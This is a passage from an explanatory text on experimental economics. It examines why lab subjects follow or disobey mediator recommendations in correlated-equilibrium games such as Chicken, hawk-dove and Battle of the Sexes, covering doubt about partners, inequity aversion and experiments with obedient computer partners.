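The obedience constraint assumes that the other player obeys, but the partners in this experiment often didn't. The observed follow rates show roughly whether obeying was still worthwhile. Duffy and Feltovich do not report the following calculation, which uses their averages and so ignores differences between sessions.

With the payoffs in the worked example, cooperating earns 5q − 2 points more than defecting if the other player defects with probability q. In the good treatment, a player who hears D knows that the other heard C. Players disobeyed 26.8 per cent of C recommendations, so q is 0.268 and defecting is better by about 0.7 points. The table gives the gain in points from obeying in each case.

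| Treatment | Recommendation | Gain if the other always obeys | Gain at the observed follow rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | D | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Good | C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nash | D | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Nash | C | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Bad | D | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Bad | C | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Very good | D | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Very good | C | −1.4 | 0.0 |

Obeying was still the best reply to both recommendations in the good treatment. The small gain from obeying C remained because partners disobeyed both recommendations about equally often, so those who cooperated when told to defect offset those who defected when told to cooperate.

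In the bad treatment, players had almost no incentive to follow a D recommendation. Even if the partner always obeys, a player who hears D faces a one-in-three chance that the partner heard D as well, so defecting yields an expected 6 points and cooperating 5.67. At the observed follow rates, cooperating is better by a few hundredths of a point. Disobedience can therefore sustain itself, much as in a babbling equilibrium.

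If players obey C and D recommendations at the same rate, a player does best to follow every recommendation when that rate is above 60 per cent in the good and Nash treatments, or above 80 per cent in the bad treatment. A group that starts by obeying 70 per cent of the time would therefore have good reason to continue in the good and Nash treatments, but would have reason to stop following D recommendations in the bad one. The actual rates were 73 per cent in the good treatment, 67 per cent in the Nash treatment and 54 per cent in the bad treatment.

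Duffy and Feltovich measured the payoffs from obedience directly and reached similar conclusions. Subjects who followed more of their recommendations made more profitable choices in the good and Nash treatments, but not in the other two. Subjects were also somewhat more likely to follow a recommendation if following had worked for them before, although past success explained only a small part of their behavior.

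Duffy and Feltovich conclude instead that it is particularly hard to get people to follow an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than the available Nash equilibria. That may be true, but subjects in the bad treatment had reason to disobey if they doubted that their partners would obey at least 80 per cent of the time, even if they were content with 4.8 points. Duffy and Feltovich also report a third explanation, suggested by a referee, that the bad and very good treatments require people to reason with probabilities such as 1/3 and 8/9, while the good and Nash treatments involve only certainty or an even chance.

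In Chicken, it is hard to tell whether people ignore the mediator because the payoff is low or because they doubt that their partner will obey. The bad treatment pays poorly because it sometimes recommends mutual defection, which also makes a D recommendation risky to follow. An experimenter could reduce this risk while keeping the payoff low by recommending mutual defection 15 per cent of the time instead of 20. The average payoff would be 5.1, still less than in the mixed equilibrium, but obeying D would gain 0.7 points with an obedient partner and would remain worthwhile if partners followed at least 71 per cent of their recommendations. If people still ignored the mediator, the low payoff would be a more convincing explanation. An experimenter could also remove the doubt by pairing each subject with a computer that is certain to obey.

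### Public and private devices with equal payoffs

The good treatment pays more on average than the Nash treatment, but its C recommendation has a smaller margin and doesn't reveal what the other player heard. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) uses payoffs for Chicken that remove some of these differences.

| | Player 2 defects | Player 2 cooperates |
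|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, 2 | 17, 11 |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 11, 17 | 14, 14 |

Bone and colleagues' public device is a fair coin that picks one of the two outcomes in which only one player defects. Their private device picks each of those outcomes, or mutual cooperation, with probability 1/3. If everyone obeys, both devices give each player 14 points on average, and no correlated equilibrium gives the pair a higher total. With the private device, a player who disobeys either recommendation loses 3 points on average if the partner obeys. With the public device, a player who disobeys a recommendation to defect also loses 3, but one who disobeys a recommendation to cooperate loses 9, because the partner is sure to defect. Bone and colleagues therefore expected players told to cooperate to obey more often with the public device, and expected no other differences.

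In the experiment, 96 students at the University of York played 20 rounds with changing partners in groups of eight, with six groups for each device. The instructions explained what players could infer from a recommendation and why obeying would pay if the partner obeyed. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that players followed.

| | Public device | Private device |
|---|---|---|
| D recommendations | 69.2 | 65.2 |
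| C recommendations | 87.7 | 75.4 |
| All, rounds 1–10 | 75.6 | 74.4 |
| All, rounds 11–20 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| All 20 rounds | 78.4 | 71.9 |

The difference between the overall rates of 78.4 and 71.9 per cent was not statistically significant. The difference for C recommendations was significant (p = 0.016), as Bone and colleagues had expected. They had not expected subjects to follow C recommendations more often than D recommendations with the private device, where the theoretical incentives were equal. The evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.076).

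There were no rounds without recommendations, so the only available benchmark is the mixed equilibrium, in which players cooperate 75 per cent of the time. Subjects cooperated 75.4 per cent of the time when the private device recommended C, which is too close to that benchmark to show by itself that the recommendations influenced them. But they cooperated only 35 per cent of the time when it recommended D, so they clearly took notice of the device. With the public device, they cooperated 88 per cent of the time after C and 31 per cent after D.

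Bone and colleagues equalised the incentives on the assumption that partners obey, and actual partners made them unequal again. In this game, cooperating is better than defecting by 12q − 3 points, so a player should defect only if the other's chance of defecting is below 25 per cent. A player who hears D knows that the partner heard C, whichever device is in use. With the public device, 12 per cent of the players who heard C defected, so obeying D gained about 1.5 points. With the private device it was 25 per cent, and obeying D gained almost nothing. (Bone and colleagues do not report this calculation either.)

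Doubt can thus spread from one recommendation to the other. A player who hears C from the private device doesn't know whether the partner heard C or D, so the case for cooperating is less obvious than with the public device. Some of these players defect, which makes defection riskier for players who hear D, even though they know what their partners heard. The changes over time fit this account. Between the first and second halves of the experiment, the follow rate for D fell from 71 to 60 per cent with the private device but rose from 65 to 73 per cent with the public one.

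Ziegler ran a related experiment on persuasion, in which a sender chooses signals to influence other people's actions. Theory predicted that private signals would be more persuasive when players want to do the opposite of what others do, as in Chicken, but public signals worked just as well. In both experiments, private signals did less well than theory predicted. If secrecy makes players less sure of each other, a mediator's private recommendations may help less than they would in theory.

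### Disobeying in order to cooperate

Subjects disobeyed 31 per cent of the public device's D recommendations, which went to the favoured players. Doubt that their partners would cooperate doesn't explain this, because the partners did so 88 per cent of the time. Disobeying lowered the favoured players' payoff by about 1.5 points on average. When the partner obeyed, a favoured player who cooperated got 14 instead of 17, and the partner got 14 instead of 11.

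Bone and colleagues suggest that some subjects disobeyed to reach mutual cooperation, which the public device never recommends. They describe such players as averse to inequality, meaning willing to give up some payoff to avoid an unequal result. Equality is the only attraction of mutual cooperation in this game, since the pair gets a total of 28 points either way.

Caution could also explain the choice. A favoured player who defects gets 17 or 2, while one who cooperates gets 14 or 11. Bone and colleagues say that cooperating may look almost like a dominant strategy, because it never does much worse than defecting and sometimes does far better. A very cautious player might accept a lower average to avoid the 2. The stakes were small, though. Subjects earned three pence a point over 20 rounds, so the difference between 17 and 2 was 45 pence.

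Some evidence from Duffy and Feltovich's experiment is harder to explain by caution. In both their good and Nash treatments, a D recommendation means that the partner was told to play C. Partners followed C recommendations slightly more often in the Nash treatment, so defecting was a little safer there. But subjects followed D recommendations only 57 per cent of the time in the Nash treatment, compared with 74 per cent in the good treatment.

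The good mediator sometimes recommends mutual cooperation, but the coin in the Nash treatment never does. People who wanted that outcome could get it a third of the time by obeying the good mediator, but had to disobey the coin. Mutual cooperation was also more attractive than in the York experiment, because it raised the pair's total from 12 to 14. That may be why Bone and colleagues found no similar difference. Their participants followed 69 per cent of D recommendations from the public device and 65 per cent from the private one. This explanation is tentative because each Pittsburgh treatment had only four sessions, and Duffy and Feltovich didn't test this comparison.

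The coin toss in the Battle of the Sexes offered the same two outcomes as the Nash treatment in Chicken. But if both players chose the action that favoured the other, they got nothing in the Battle of the Sexes and 7 each in Chicken. Favoured players disobeyed about 2 per cent of the time in the first game and 43 per cent in the second. The two experiments used different students, instructions and numbers of rounds, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the 7s. But it is too large to ignore, and favoured players had no obvious reason to disobey in the Battle of the Sexes.

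Bone, Drouvelis and Ray (2013), in *Coordination in 2 x 2 Games by Following Recommendations from Correlated Equilibria*, made this kind of comparison within a single project. They tested Chicken and two versions of the Battle of the Sexes with public and private devices that had the same expected payoffs. Coordination and follow rates varied significantly between treatments, and they explained the differences by examining what players chose when they disobeyed. The 2024 paper is a revised version of part of this work, so the two are not independent evidence. It also describes a parallel paper on public recommendations, in which the frequency of the cooperative outcome differed significantly between games, and presents this as a sign that players who disobey are often trying to cooperate.

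A favoured player who disobeys by cooperating has rejected the recommended equilibrium for an outcome the partner would also prefer. The usual explanations for a low follow rate, that players misunderstand the recommendation or hold out for a larger share, don't fit this behaviour. In the Nash treatment, both players cooperated in 32 per cent of games, although the mediator never recommended it. Counting every disobeyed recommendation as a coordination failure would include these games, even though the pair did better than if both had obeyed.

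Mutual cooperation is still fragile because it is not an equilibrium. Unfavoured players who come to expect generosity have a reason to exploit it. With the Pittsburgh payoffs, an unfavoured player does better to defect once favoured players disobey more than 60 per cent of their D recommendations. The observed rate was 43 per cent, so unfavoured players still did best to cooperate, and 78 per cent of them did.

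### Recommending an equilibrium that is worse for both

The bad treatment mixes three outcomes, so it is a complicated test of whether people will accept an inferior equilibrium. The stag hunt is a simpler test. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. Both do better if they both hunt the stag than if they both hunt hares, but once both are hunting hares, neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant because it is better for both. They call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant if hunting hares is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do.

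Like a recommendation to hunt the stag, a recommendation to hunt hares satisfies the obedience constraint, but people may not follow it. Kuang et al. (2007) call the effect of advice an empirical question, particularly when the advice conflicts with payoff dominance or risk dominance.

Some economists, including Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) in *Credible assignments in coordination games*, discuss this in terms of credible assignments. Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio (2005), in *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games*, define a credible assignment as one that participants follow, so an experimenter has to try an assignment to find out whether it is credible. They found it difficult to assign the efficient outcome credibly when four people each decided how much to contribute to a common good and the assignment treated everyone alike. As in the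 very good treatment, the fact that a plan would benefit everyone was not enough to make people follow it.

A recommendation to play the better equilibrium of a stag hunt can be very effective. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, which builds on the work of van Huyck and colleagues, reports that most subjects failed to coordinate on that equilibrium without a recommendation, but most always did with one. This is good evidence of a selection failure, since both players preferred the same equilibrium and needed only some assurance that the other would aim for it. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done if the experimenter had recommended the worse equilibrium.

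Brandts and Macleod (1995), in *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play*, recommended various Nash equilibria to subjects and observed whether they played them. The results depended partly on whether the equilibrium was "perfect", which means roughly that it would survive a small chance of mistakes, although in principle subjects should play any Nash equilibrium recommended to them. Suppose two actions pay a player the same if the other player obeys, but the recommended one pays less if the other slips. Obeying is then consistent with equilibrium, but any doubt about whether the other will obey makes it a poor choice. Payoffs that subjects would receive only if someone deviated from the equilibrium also influenced their choices.

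Those payoffs could make an inferior recommendation either fragile or robust. Suppose a stag is worth 9 to each hunter when both hunt it, a hare is always worth 7, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A player told to hunt hares should ignore the recommendation only if the partner's follow rate is below 2/9, or about 22 per cent. In the bad treatment of Chicken, a player should ignore a D recommendation once that rate drops below 80 per cent. Both recommendations lead to an inferior equilibrium, but the one in the stag hunt is worth following even when the partner is much less likely to follow.

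## Partners who are certain to obey

Doubt that the partner will obey could explain much of the disobedience in Chicken, but so could dislike of the recommended outcomes. In *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) tried to separate these explanations in a hawk-dove (Chicken) game by replacing some partners with robots, computer programs that always followed their recommendations.

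| | Player 2 chooses hawk | Player 2 chooses dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses hawk** | 3, 3 | 48, 9 |
| **Player 1 chooses dove** | 9, 48 | 39, 39 |

The mediator made private recommendations. With probability 0.375 it recommended hawk to player 1 and dove to player 2, and with the same probability it recommended the reverse. The rest of the time, with probability 0.25, it recommended dove to both. If everyone obeys, each player expects

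**0.375 · 48 + 0.375 · 9 + 0.25 · 39 = 31.125**

If a fair coin picked one of the two pure equilibria, each player would expect 28.5 points. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses hawk with probability 0.6 and expects 21 points. Duffy and Feltovich, who reprint the game, give this last average as 20.4. Changing any single payoff by a whole number would not produce that figure, so the error is probably in the average, not the payoffs.

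### A recommendation with nothing to spare

A player who hears "hawk" knows that the partner heard "dove". If the partner obeys, hawk pays 48 and dove pays 39, so the player has a clear reason to obey. A player who hears "dove" knows only that the partner heard "hawk" with probability 0.6. If the partner obeys, the two choices pay:

- *Dove:* 0.6 · 9 + 0.4 · 39 = 21
- *Hawk:* 0.6 · 3 + 0.4 · 48 = 21

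The obedience constraint therefore holds, but only with equality. The device recommends mutual dove as often as a correlated equilibrium of this game can, which makes it the most profitable symmetric equilibrium but leaves no margin for error.

With human partners, a little doubt about whether they will obey is enough to break the tie. If partners follow each recommendation 80 per cent of the time, a player who hears "dove" meets a hawk with probability 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.2, or 0.56. The expected payoff is 22.2 from dove and 22.8 from hawk, so disobeying is slightly better. Disobeying is also better at any other follow rate below 100 per cent, as long as the rate is the same for both recommendations.

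As with the three-outcome mediator in the worked example, the damaging doubt is about whether a partner told to play hawk will do so. Doubt matters much less to a player told to play hawk, because hawk remains the better choice on average unless partners disobey more than 60 per cent of their dove recommendations.

The mediator could have given players some protection against disobedient partners with only a small loss in average points. If it had recommended mutual dove 10 per cent of the time instead of 25, obedient players would still have averaged 29.55 points, more than with the coin. Obeying "dove" would have remained worthwhile even with partners who followed only about two-thirds of their recommendations.

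### Three kinds of partner

Cason and Sharma compared three conditions.

| Condition | Who chooses the partner's action | Who receives the partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | A person, who may disobey | The same person |
| Unpaid robot | A program that always obeys | Nobody |
| Paid robot | A program that always obeys | A person who makes no choice |

If subjects disobey recommendations when playing with people because they doubt their partners will obey, they should obey more with either robot, whether or not a person collects its earnings. If they disobey because they care how much someone else gets, they should obey with the unpaid robot but disobey again when a person collects the robot's earnings. The unpaid robot alone can't separate the two explanations, because it removes both the doubt and the other person.

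Cason and Sharma found that subjects with human partners were reluctant to follow certain recommendations. Subjects with robot partners were able to implement the correlated equilibrium, even when a person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma concluded that the problem was "the lack of mutual knowledge of conjectures, rather than social preferences". A conjecture is a player's belief about what the other will do, and conjectures are mutual knowledge if each player knows the other's.

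Duffy and Feltovich call Cason and Sharma's verdict, that "players frequently reject recommendations", somewhat pessimistic, because they put obedience with human partners at roughly 80 per cent. Players who kept to the mixed equilibrium would appear to follow this device 47.5 per cent of the time, so 80 per cent is a large effect, larger than the one Duffy and Feltovich found with their own good recommendations.

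Subjects with human partners also earned well above the mixed equilibrium payoff of 21 points, though less than the 31.125 the device offered. If players independently follow each recommendation 80 per cent of the time, they average about 28 points, which is 70 per cent of the way from the lower figure to the higher.

Duffy and Feltovich also report that obedience was typically higher still in the added treatments. But with human obedience already at 80 per cent, the robots could raise it by at most 20 points. The comparison therefore tests why a minority of recommendations failed and gives little evidence about why subjects followed the rest. Duffy and Feltovich add that Cason and Sharma recommended only an equilibrium that paid more than the Nash equilibria. Subjects might have followed the recommendations simply to earn more.

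### What certainty can explain

The inference assumes that subjects obeyed the robots' device because they no longer doubted that their partner would obey. Removing that doubt takes away a reason to disobey, but a subject with a robot partner still had little to gain from obeying in this game. Choosing hawk in every round, whatever the mediator recommended, would average 31.125 points, exactly as much as obeying.

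Subjects who obeyed must have had some other reason to choose dove when they heard "dove". One plausible reason is caution. Dove pays 9 or 39 and hawk pays 3 or 48, with the same odds and the same average, so anyone who dislikes risk should prefer dove. Other subjects may have followed the advice because doing so didn't lower their average payoff. *Correlated beliefs* (Cason, Sharma and Vadovič, 2020) cites an experiment by Guillen and Hing in which subjects responded to a third party's messages even against their own interest.

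This weakens the claim that subjects obeyed because they had worked out the equilibrium. It has little effect on the claim about doubt, because caution and deference were presumably present with human partners too. The difference was that human partners might disobey, and a small loss from obeying "dove" can change the decision of people who are close to indifferent.

It is also somewhat unclear what the subjects doubted. In 2007 Cason and Sharma blamed a lack of mutual knowledge of conjectures. Cason and colleagues later summarised the same result as showing that private signals can induce correlated equilibria as long as players have mutual knowledge of rationality. These are different requirements. A player may doubt that their partner can follow the odds, or may think the partner capable but still expect them to disobey. A robot partner removes both worries, so the experiment can't distinguish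 them. Clearer instructions might remove the first, but the second could persist even among players who all understand the game.

### Whether a beneficiary is like an opponent

The paid robot, whose earnings go to another person, is meant to restore any concern the subject has for someone else's payoff. The next table shows what was at stake for the subject and for that person, calculated from the payoffs and the device.

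| Recommendation to the subject | Subject's choice | Subject's average payoff | Recipient's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Hawk | 48 | 9 |
| Hawk | Dove | 39 | 39 |
| Dove | Dove | 21 | 44.4 |
| Dove | Hawk | 21 | 5.4 |

A generous subject who hears "hawk" can give up 9 points so that the recipient gets 30 more. Anyone who values the recipient's points at more than 0.3 of their own should do so, and there is no risk because the robot is certain to obey. The paid robot is therefore a better test of generosity than a human partner, who might choose hawk and leave the generous player with 9 points.

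After a dove recommendation, generosity has the opposite effect. The subject expects 21 points either way, but obeying gives the recipient about eight times as much as disobeying does, so even a faint wish to be kind would favour obedience. High obedience with the paid robot therefore shows only that subjects had no social preferences strong enough to make them disobey, not that they had none at all.

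Subjects who dislike falling behind should disobey a recommendation to play dove. Obeying gives a subject a 60 per cent chance of ending 39 points behind the recipient, while disobeying gives no chance of ending behind and a 40 per cent chance of ending 39 points ahead. Both choices have the same average payoff, so even a slight aversion to being worse off than someone else should lead a subject to choose hawk, unless caution outweighs it. Cason and Sharma needed most subjects to follow both recommendations to implement the equilibrium, so they have fairly good evidence that neither generosity nor envy towards a recipient was a strong motive.

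The difficulty is that the recipient, unlike an opponent, hasn't done anything, and people react to how others treat them as well as to the final division of money. A subject may not mind when a robot's move gives a bystander 48 points, but resent an opponent who takes the same 48 by choosing hawk. Theories in which people care only about the final division predict the same behaviour in both cases. But the fairness ratings in McAdams and Nadler's experiment suggest that subjects judge each other's conduct as well as their own winnings.

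Subjects could also act on resentment at little loss to themselves. If an opponent has chosen hawk, a player who answers with hawk instead of dove loses 6 points and lowers the opponent's payoff by 45. A subject who wanted to punish greedy opponents could disobey "dove" with human partners and obey it with the paid robot, which is the same pattern that doubt about human partners' obedience would produce.

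Kinder motives could produce the same pattern. Some favoured players in the Chicken experiments at Pittsburgh and York seem to have disobeyed because they hoped for mutual cooperation. People may try this only with a partner who can also cooperate. A robot that follows every recommendation can't, and neither can its beneficiary, although the beneficiary can still receive a gift.

Cason and Sharma's design therefore separates doubt that the partner will obey from concern about the partner's payoffs better than it separates that doubt from concern about what the partner chooses to do. An experimenter could improve the second separation by using an unpaid robot that disobeys one recommendation in five at random. If subjects became as disobedient as they were with people, doubt would be enough to explain the original result, because subjects would have no human partner to resent or help. If they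 kept obeying, some feeling about human partners would be a better explanation.

### What people expect of each other

Cason and Sharma inferred doubt from what their subjects did. Later, in games without a mediator, Cason and colleagues asked people directly what they expected others to do. Subjects played 11 two-by-two games, with a new opponent each time and no feedback between games. Another 101 people predicted the results by ranking each game's four possible outcomes from most to least likely, and earned more if they had ranked the actual outcome high.

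Some rankings make sense only if the predictor expects the two players' choices to be correlated. Suppose a predictor ranks (up, left) above (up, right). If the players choose independently, the column player must be more likely to choose left than right, so (down, left) should also rank above (down, right). A predictor who instead ranks (down, right) above (down, left) must think that the column player's choice is correlated with the row player's.

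In ten of the 11 games, between 45 and 80 per cent of predictors gave a ranking that implied the players' choices were correlated. In the other, a strictly competitive game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, 21 per cent did. The players had no way to correlate their choices, and the predictors had seen photographs of the procedure that kept those choices independent. Confusion about probability doesn't seem to be the reason. When Cason and colleagues asked another 46 people to predict games in which draws from two bingo cages determined the actions, only 4 to 11 per cent of rankings implied correlation.

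The predictors were much too optimistic. In one game, both players got 6 if they matched and 1 if they didn't. Of the 101 predictors, 61 ranked the two matching outcomes as equally likely, and more likely than either way of failing to match, but only 16 of the 36 actual pairs matched.

In Cason and colleagues' interpretation, people expect others to coordinate somehow but don't know on which outcome. That nearly describes a selection failure from a player's point of view.

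These beliefs are in some tension with the explanation of the robot experiment, since people who overestimate how well strangers coordinate without help might be expected to trust strangers to follow a mediator. The two findings don't contradict each other, because none of the 11 games was hawk-dove and no one received recommendations. Expecting some coordination is also compatible with the small amount of doubt that is enough to break a tie. But *Correlated beliefs* doesn't provide independent evidence that the 2007 subjects distrusted their partners. Cason and colleagues left open whether predictions would agree with correlated equilibrium in hawk-dove games, and studied those games in *Correlated Equilibria and Forecasts based on Naïve Play in Hawk-Dove Games* (2022).

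Asking the players themselves what they expected might not have settled the matter either. Of the 101 predictors, 48 had first played the games. In the symmetric prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, their own choices matched the outcome they thought most likely 67 to 85 per cent of the time. People often assume that others will act as they do. Cason and colleagues report that Rubinstein and Salant (2016) found this pattern even in hawk-dove, where people who expected their opponent to choose hawk were more likely to choose hawk themselves. The best reply to hawk is dove, so the expectation probably didn't cause the choice.

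A subject who has already decided to disobey may say that the partner will disobey too. The decision would then have caused the doubt, and an experimenter who relied on stated beliefs would wrongly conclude that the doubt caused the decision. When the partner is a robot, the experimenter sets its reliability and tells the subject what it is, so a difference in obedience can't come from subjects projecting their own plans onto the partner.

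## Recommendations that leave one player worse off

Even a player who is sure that the partner will obey may refuse a recommendation because it makes the partner much richer. Similarly, in the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Some people turn down a small amount if the proposer would keep much more. *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) tested whether people refuse a mediator's unfavourable recommendations for the same reason.

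They used a Battle of the Sexes with two positive payoffs, M and n, where M is the larger.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0, 0 | M, n |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | n, M | 0, 0 |

The players coordinate by choosing different actions, and each would rather be the one who plays A. A computer tells one player to choose A and the other to choose B, with each assignment equally likely. Both know that their recommendations are always opposite, so the device is public. If both obey, each expects (M + n)/2 before the recommendations arrive. Afterwards, the player told to choose A expects M and the other expects n.

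Anbarcı and colleagues called the game with those payoffs G(M, n) and chose six versions. In G(7,1), G(10,1) and G(13,1), the unfavoured player gets 1 while the gap between the players' payoffs grows. In G(7,1), G(10,4) and G(13,7), the gap stays at 6 while the unfavoured player's payoff rises. The sixth version is G(10,7).

The 288 subjects were mostly undergraduates at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. Each played one game, with 48 subjects per game, and changed partners within a group of four. They played nine rounds without recommendations, nine with automatic recommendations and nine with voluntary ones, where one randomly chosen player in each pair decided whether both would receive a recommendation. The voluntary rounds always came last. After every round, subjects saw both actions and their own payoff. The experimenters paid them for one round of each kind at one lira a point, when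 lunch in the university cafeteria cost six to ten lira.

### How much inequality a player will accept

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) built a widely used model of inequity aversion, or dislike of unequal results. In it, a player who gets x while the partner gets y has utility

**U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)**

The parameter α measures how much the player dislikes each point of being behind, and β how much they dislike each point of being ahead. A selfish player has α = β = 0.

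Suppose the unfavoured player is certain that the partner will obey and play A. Following the recommendation to play B gives the unfavoured player n points but leaves them M − n points behind, for a utility of n − α(M − n). Playing A gives both players nothing, for a utility of 0. The unfavoured player therefore follows if

**α ≤ n/(M − n)**

In G(10,1), for example, following the recommendation gives the less favoured player a utility of 1 − 9α, so anyone with α above 1/9 would rather both got nothing. In G(10,7) the utility is 7 − 3α, and only someone with α above 7/3 would refuse. The favoured player would still follow, because playing A with an obedient partner gives a utility of M − β(M − n), which is positive as long as β is below 1.

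The next table lists the games in order of this threshold. The third column gives the share of B choices when nobody received a recommendation, as a baseline for judging the recommendations' effect.

| Game | Threshold for α | B chosen without a recommendation (%) | B recommendations followed, automatic (%) | A recommendations followed, automatic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(13,1) | 0.08 | 18.3 | 40.7 | 91.7 |
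| G(10,1) | 0.11 | 19.7 | 46.8 | 87.0 |
| G(7,1) | 0.17 | 23.6 | 57.9 | 91.2 |
| G(10,4) | 0.67 | 31.5 | 67.1 | 94.4 |
| G(13,7) | 1.17 | 38.4 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| G(10,7) | 2.33 | 41.0 | 84.3 | 91.7 |

Unfavoured players followed more often each time the threshold rose, from 40.7 per cent in G(13,1) to 84.3 per cent in G(10,7). The trend was statistically significant both when only the gap changed and when only the unfavoured payoff changed. Favoured players followed 87 to 94 per cent of the time, with no clear pattern across the games. Even in G(13,1), where most unfavoured players refused, subjects chose B more than twice as often after a recommendation to do so as without one.

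These rates also roughly match what earlier measurements of α suggest. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 (95 per cent interval 0.302 to 0.642). Someone with the mean value would refuse in the three games where n is 1 and follow in the other three. But the mean is a poor guide to how many people lie on each side of a threshold, and a majority did follow in G(7,1).

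Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, which Anbarcı and colleagues cite, put 90 per cent of people at or below an α of 1. If so, at most 10 per cent of unfavoured players should have refused the recommendation in G(13,7), but 21 per cent did. Inequity aversion probably wasn't the only reason they disobeyed.

### A selfish player with doubts

Anbarcı and colleagues compare inequity aversion with selfishness, but their selfish players have no doubts about their partners. In one version, players are in equilibrium and expect their partners to obey. In another, players reason in levels. The simplest type blindly follows recommendations, the next type plays the best reply to that one, and so on. If everyone is selfish, each type expects obedience and so obeys. The follow rate would then be 100 per cent in all six games, which the experiment clearly rules out.

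A selfish player might doubt that the partner will obey, however. Let q be the probability that the favoured partner plays A as recommended. The unfavoured player expects qn from playing B and (1 − q)M from playing A, and so should follow only if

**q ≥ M/(M + n)**

In G(10,1), the break-even belief that the favoured partner will obey is 10/11, or 90.9 per cent. A selfish player who thinks that one favoured partner in ten will disobey should refuse, because a 10 per cent chance of 10 is worth more than a 90 per cent chance of 1. In G(10,7), the same player should follow unless they expect the partner to disobey more than 41 per cent of the time.

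Both conditions depend only on the ratio n/M. As that ratio rises, the threshold for α rises and the break-even belief falls, so following becomes more attractive under both explanations. Both therefore rank the six games in the same order, as they would for any other values of M and n. The order of the follow rates, which is the main evidence for inequity aversion, fits a population of selfish players who are doubtful just as well.

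Anbarcı and colleagues also point to the difference between favoured and unfavoured players. Subjects nearly always followed recommendations to play A, so they evidently understood the device. This suggests, on their account, that some of those who refused to play B would "knowingly avoid a positive but inequitable payoff". The first inference is convincing, but the second doesn't follow. A selfish favoured player should obey as long as the partner does so with probability at least n/(M + n). This threshold is 9 per cent in G(10,1) and never more than 41 per cent in these games, so doubt about the partner would hardly affect favoured players either.

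The two explanations lead to different diagnoses of the same failure. If the unfavoured player would rather both players get nothing than get 1 while the partner gets 10, the failure is a conflict over outcomes. If the player would accept the 1 but doesn't trust the partner to play A, it is a selection failure.

How often favoured players obeyed determines whether unfavoured players gained by refusing. The next table compares these follow rates with the break-even belief and gives the average points an unfavoured player gained by following. Anbarcı and colleagues do not report this comparison; the break-even beliefs and gains are calculated here from their payoffs and average follow rates.

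| Game | Break-even belief (%) | A followed, automatic (%) | Gain from following B, automatic | A followed, voluntary (%) | Gain from following B, voluntary | B followed, voluntary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(13,1) | 92.9 | 91.7 | −0.2 | 91.7 | −0.2 | 47.3 |
| G(10,1) | 90.9 | 87.0 | −0.4 | 98.2 | 0.8 | 49.7 |
| G(7,1) | 87.5 | 91.2 | 0.3 | 97.7 | 0.8 | 80.6 |
| G(10,4) | 71.4 | 94.4 | 3.2 | 97.5 | 3.7 | 86.4 |
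| G(13,7) | 65.0 | 87.0 | 4.4 | 96.2 | 6.2 | 97.5 |
| G(10,7) | 58.8 | 91.7 | 5.6 | 97.8 | 6.6 | 95.0 |

With automatic recommendations, unfavoured players in G(10,1) could expect to earn more by disobeying. The favoured players obeyed 87.0 per cent of the time, and following was worthwhile only if they obeyed at least 90.9 per cent of the time. Disobeying was also slightly more profitable in G(13,1). These are the two games in which fewer than half of the unfavoured players followed their recommendations. A purely selfish player with accurate beliefs would have disobeyed in both, so the automatic rounds can't establish that the players who refused cared about inequality.

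The selfish explanation fits the voluntary rounds less well. In G(10,1), favoured players now obeyed 98.2 per cent of the time, and an unfavoured player who followed gained 0.8 points on average, but only 49.7 per cent of unfavoured players followed, hardly more than before. Inequity aversion explains this better, because a more reliable partner doesn't make the gap between 10 and 1 easier to accept.

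A comparison with G(7,1) supports the same conclusion. Unfavoured players gained about 0.8 points by following the recommendation in both games, but in G(7,1), where the gap was 6 points rather than 9, 80.6 per cent of them followed it.

Neither account easily explains the size of that difference. For inequity aversion alone to explain it, about three in ten people would need an α between 0.11 and 0.17. With automatic recommendations, the difference between the same two games was only 11 points. Each game had just 12 groups of four, so part of the larger difference may be due to chance.

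### What the subjects could have believed

Selfishness could still explain the follow rates if the unfavoured players were too pessimistic about what their partners would do. Anbarcı and colleagues didn't measure these expectations. Their questionnaire covered only risk, money and trust in friends. They also don't discuss the break-even belief as a rival explanation for the follow rates.

Subjects had little evidence about how often favoured partners obey. Over nine rounds of automatic recommendations, each subject met only four or five favoured partners. If disobedience was spread evenly, a little under half of the subjects in G(10,1) would have seen at least one of those partners disobey. A subject who saw one of ten favoured partners disobey would estimate the obedience rate at 90 per cent, just under the break-even point of 90.9 per cent. Even a subject who saw nine out of nine obey couldn't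 be confident that the true rate was above that point.

After a round in which following the recommendation had worked, or would have worked, subjects were more likely to follow the next one, by up to about 30 percentage points when it was unfavourable to them. A player who disliked inequality but was certain that favoured partners would obey would have no reason to react this way. Doubt about whether partners would obey therefore seems to have had some effect, although it is difficult to say how much.

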